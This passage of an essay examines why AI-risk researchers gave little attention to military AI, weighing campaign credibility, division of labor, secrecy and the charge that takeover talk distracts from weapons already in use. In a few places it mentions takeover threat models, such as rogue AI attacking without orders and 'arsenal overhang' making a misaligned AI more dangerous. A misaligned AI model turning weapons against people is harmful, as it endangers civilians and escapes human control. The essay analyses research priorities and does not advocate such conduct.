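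Another reader considered most regulation harmful and wanted to see a precise proposal before anyone campaigned. He argued that lawmakers would remember who had talked them into a bad rule on weapons and would not listen to the same people about AI alignment. Aguirre answered that armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons with or without a treaty. He thought the ban on biological weapons was a fairer comparison than domestic regulation.

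The second reader worried about credibility, which is close to the worry behind the Terminator comparison. He disliked the institute's "viral campaigns with satirical videos and dramatic presentation". *Slaughterbots*, rather than *The Terminator*, helped to put him off the cause.

Doubts about a ban should have discouraged campaigning but not research, and that is roughly what happened among people who already worked on the subject. Founders Pledge listed the popularity of an impractical ban as one of three reasons autonomous weapons were neglected. Like Simmons-Edler and colleagues, it proposed other measures. Paul Scharre also considered a total ban unlikely, and thought "circuit breakers" were vital. He was speaking to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on problems such as AI risk. He was particularly worried about nuclear command, where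 weapons must always work when commanders give the order and never work without it.

None of these people dropped military AI because they had doubts about a ban, but some outsiders may have. The Future of Life Institute's campaign was the AI-risk community's most visible work on weapons, so someone who thought the campaign misguided could easily have lost interest in the whole subject.

### Somebody else's problem

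If AI-risk researchers had left autonomous weapons to disarmament groups, we would expect them to have neglected the questions those groups were already answering, such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, and to have taken up the questions the groups left alone. This division of labor existed, and it helps explain why AI-risk writing contains so little about the laws of war.

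Fear of the Terminator comparison is a poor explanation for the neglect of other military threats. Ruhl found that strategic risks such as escalation and nuclear instability were neglected. Hardly anyone in the AI-risk community worked on them, even though they are the military risks closest to its own interest in catastrophe.

Cyber operations were overlooked in a similar way. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) concerns AI agents that armed forces might use to attack infrastructure. It blames both "AI safety researchers and military AI ethicists" for underestimating the catastrophic risks, although they were best placed to consider them. Disarmament groups care about weapons that kill people directly, and takeover researchers mostly care about AI systems that attack without orders. A military cyber agent that obeys its orders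 falls outside both concerns. It also looks nothing like a Terminator, so fear of the film can hardly be why both groups missed it.

Aguirre rejected the objection that autonomous weapons were "somebody else's problem", arguing that only a few organisations were working hard on them. Bogosian gave a better version of the objection when he asked advocates to compare work on autonomous weapons with work on hypersonic missiles and AI cyberweapons, which raise similar worries. A donor could agree with everything in Aguirre's post and still find a better use for the money.

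### Secrecy, expertise and governments' goodwill

Anyone can open a chatbot and study how it deceives users, but studying targeting software requires access that armies seldom give. If secrecy or ignorance caused the neglect, people with military connections should have written a large share of the existing work on military threats, and on the whole they did. Scharre had worked at the Pentagon and Bogosian had served in the artillery. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues returned to the subject in 2025, their group included someone from the US Army War College. Founders Pledge reported a shortage of talent as well as money.

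Technical researchers also could not see what to do about autonomous weapons. One told Aguirre that he had found the post fairly persuasive but that it would not affect his research. He knew of no topic in technical AI safety that was especially relevant to them, and making AI do what people intend was already his job. Aguirre suggested studying whether a system can be predictable to its owner while an enemy is trying to exploit it. Another reader doubted that this was a separate question, since in computer security someone can usually break into a system that behaves unpredictably.

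This exchange shows a very common way for a subject to be neglected. A researcher agrees that it matters, looks for something he is qualified to do about it, finds nothing and returns to his usual work.

Reluctance to offend governments should have had a narrower effect, because it would discourage people from criticising armies but not from writing about terrorists with drones. Aguirre called this reluctance "terribly misguided" because American planners were making mistakes for lack of advice from AI experts. It looked more reasonable than he had suggested by 2026, after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic over two contract terms.

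Institutions that need many governments to agree have more reason to be careful. Aguirre said that existing governance bodies keep armies out of discussions of AI so that everyone will sign. If diplomats do this, the researchers who advise them will probably do the same. This may help explain why the two international reports of 2026 gave military AI so little space, although neither gave this as a reason.

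### Did takeover talk hide weapons already in use?

According to the last rival explanation, military threats got less attention because people talked about little other than scenarios resembling Skynet, rather than because researchers were too embarrassed to mention such scenarios.

In September 2026, while Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the warnings that followed were still in the news, the left-wing American magazine Jacobin interviewed Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who supports a ban on autonomous weapons. Sparrow had also helped to found ICRAC, according to *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* in Ethics & International Affairs. In *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the interviewer, Nick French, introduced him by saying that panic about AI had "reached a fever pitch" while AI was already killing people. According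 to a caption, debates about whether AI will kill us all had lost sight of this.

French's main example was a Russian drone that had killed three Ukrainian civilians that summer. *The New York Times* had described it as fully autonomous. Sparrow was more cautious, saying that someone had chosen to attack gas tanks, picked a petrol station and launched the drone towards it. The drone had recognised the tanks and crashed into them. Older weapons could do as much, including an Israeli one that circles until an enemy switches on a radar. He thought the new elements were the reported civilian deaths, the Russian use of such a drone, and a widely available Nvidia chip. But he expected armies to hand more and more decisions about targets to machines unless people joined together to prevent it.

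French and the magazine made the charge of distraction, and Sparrow's account of the drone shows why it has some merit. Working out who decided what in a case like the one at the petrol station takes patience, which readers might not have if they have just heard that AI may kill everyone within a decade.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has done the most developed work on this charge. She was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, according to AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued that discussions of how people might misuse large AI models had concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote that this focus had "occluded a much-needed conversation" about how armed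 forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets.

They gave the example of policymakers who worry about bioweapons and try to restrict the largest models, for instance by regulating any that need more than a certain amount of computing power to train. These limits don't address the personal data inside commercial models, which can help an army or its enemies find people to target.

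Their argument fits the AI companies' safety frameworks, which have thresholds for misuse but not for mistakes by a military customer. But the distraction they identified in 2024 was concern about a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, which is not the threat Skynet poses in the films. That concern could draw attention away from military threats without anyone discussing rogue machines or avoiding the subject.

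Khlaaf's criticism of takeover talk is about safety standards as well as attention, and the problem with standards would be serious even if newspapers covered military AI every day. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), AI technologists have used an alleged arms race and "speculative 'existential' risks" to discard safety thresholds that earlier generations had established. A nuclear plant must keep its failure rate below a set limit, whereas an AI company can describe a vast future danger and then propose its own tests for it. The AI Now Institute records that in September 2026, when reporters were asking how AI might kill everyone, Khlaaf replied that scientific claims must be falsifiable or they come to resemble religious ones.

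If takeover talk crowds out military AI, coverage of weapons should shrink when takeover is in the news. Takeover was in the news in the autumn of 2026, but the scattered evidence from that period points the other way. French used the alarm about takeover as the occasion for an interview about weapons. Five days later the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned hard against superintelligence, released a podcast called *Can Humans Still Control AI-Assisted Kill Chains?*. In October a British magazine published Muir's *Forget the Terminator* (2026) under a headline announcing that the age of AI weaponry was "already here". Founders Pledge claimed in 2026 that autonomous weapons had become part of public discourse "for the first time". That claim overlooks the people who had campaigned since 2012, but it does not suggest that attention was falling.

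These are examples, and a proper test would count articles on both subjects before and after Coxon's resignation. The war in Iran and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had also put military AI in the headlines, so attention to it might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Academics have only begun to examine the charge. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs it as the "Distraction Argument" and observes that scepticism about existential risk had received little rigorous treatment despite the media coverage. The same was mostly true of doubts about autonomous weapons.

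### What researchers have admitted about the film

No AI-risk researcher seems to have said, in an interview, memoir or forum post, that they left out a military scenario to avoid the Terminator comparison. If the comparison had driven researchers away from military subjects, at least one of them might have admitted it by now. They have been candid about the film in other ways, and Kelsey Piper said she avoided the comparison because people would laugh. Paul Christiano came nearest to such an admission when he accepted that he had played down robot armies, but he gave other reasons for it. Peter Asaro did say he deliberately left out a subject, but he was a weapons campaigner and the subject was takeover.

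Fear of the film comparison also poorly explains which military uses of AI researchers neglected. Maas and his colleagues agreed that, with a few exceptions, research on global catastrophes had paid "relatively little attention" to military AI. The work that did exist focused mainly on autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons. Researchers embarrassed by the comparison should have avoided these subjects in particular, since autonomous weapons suggest the Terminator and nuclear weapons suggest Skynet. Maas and his colleagues found the interest in autonomous weapons unsurprising because of the "strong resonance of 'killer robots' in the popular imagination". They traced the interest in nuclear weapons to the field's origins in the Cold War. In their account, popular culture helped to draw researchers towards autonomous weapons but not towards military uses of AI such as logistics or intelligence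 analysis.

Embarrassment about the film comparison may deter people before they begin any work on military AI. A graduate student who thinks all such work will sound like killer robots may avoid even logistics, leaving no pattern in which military topics are neglected. The result would be almost the same if researchers lacked expertise or interest, so only testimony could distinguish the explanations.

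Writers who want attention for military AI have found it easy to reject the film and still make their case. Muir's article rejects it in the headline. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) dismissed "the fantasy of machines deciding to exterminate humanity" and then argued that people ought to be afraid of military AI, because fear of nuclear war helped produce arms control.

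There is one known case of AI-risk researchers cutting material that resembled the film. Maas mentioned in a forum comment that he and his co-authors had been working on "arsenal overhang", the idea that existing weapons and nuclear forces could make a misaligned AI more dangerous. They cut it from their chapter, and although it is very close to what happens in *Terminator 2*, the reason he gave was "length and focus". He also discussed the idea openly on the forum and said it belonged to a larger project, which suggests that they didn't cut it out of embarrassment.
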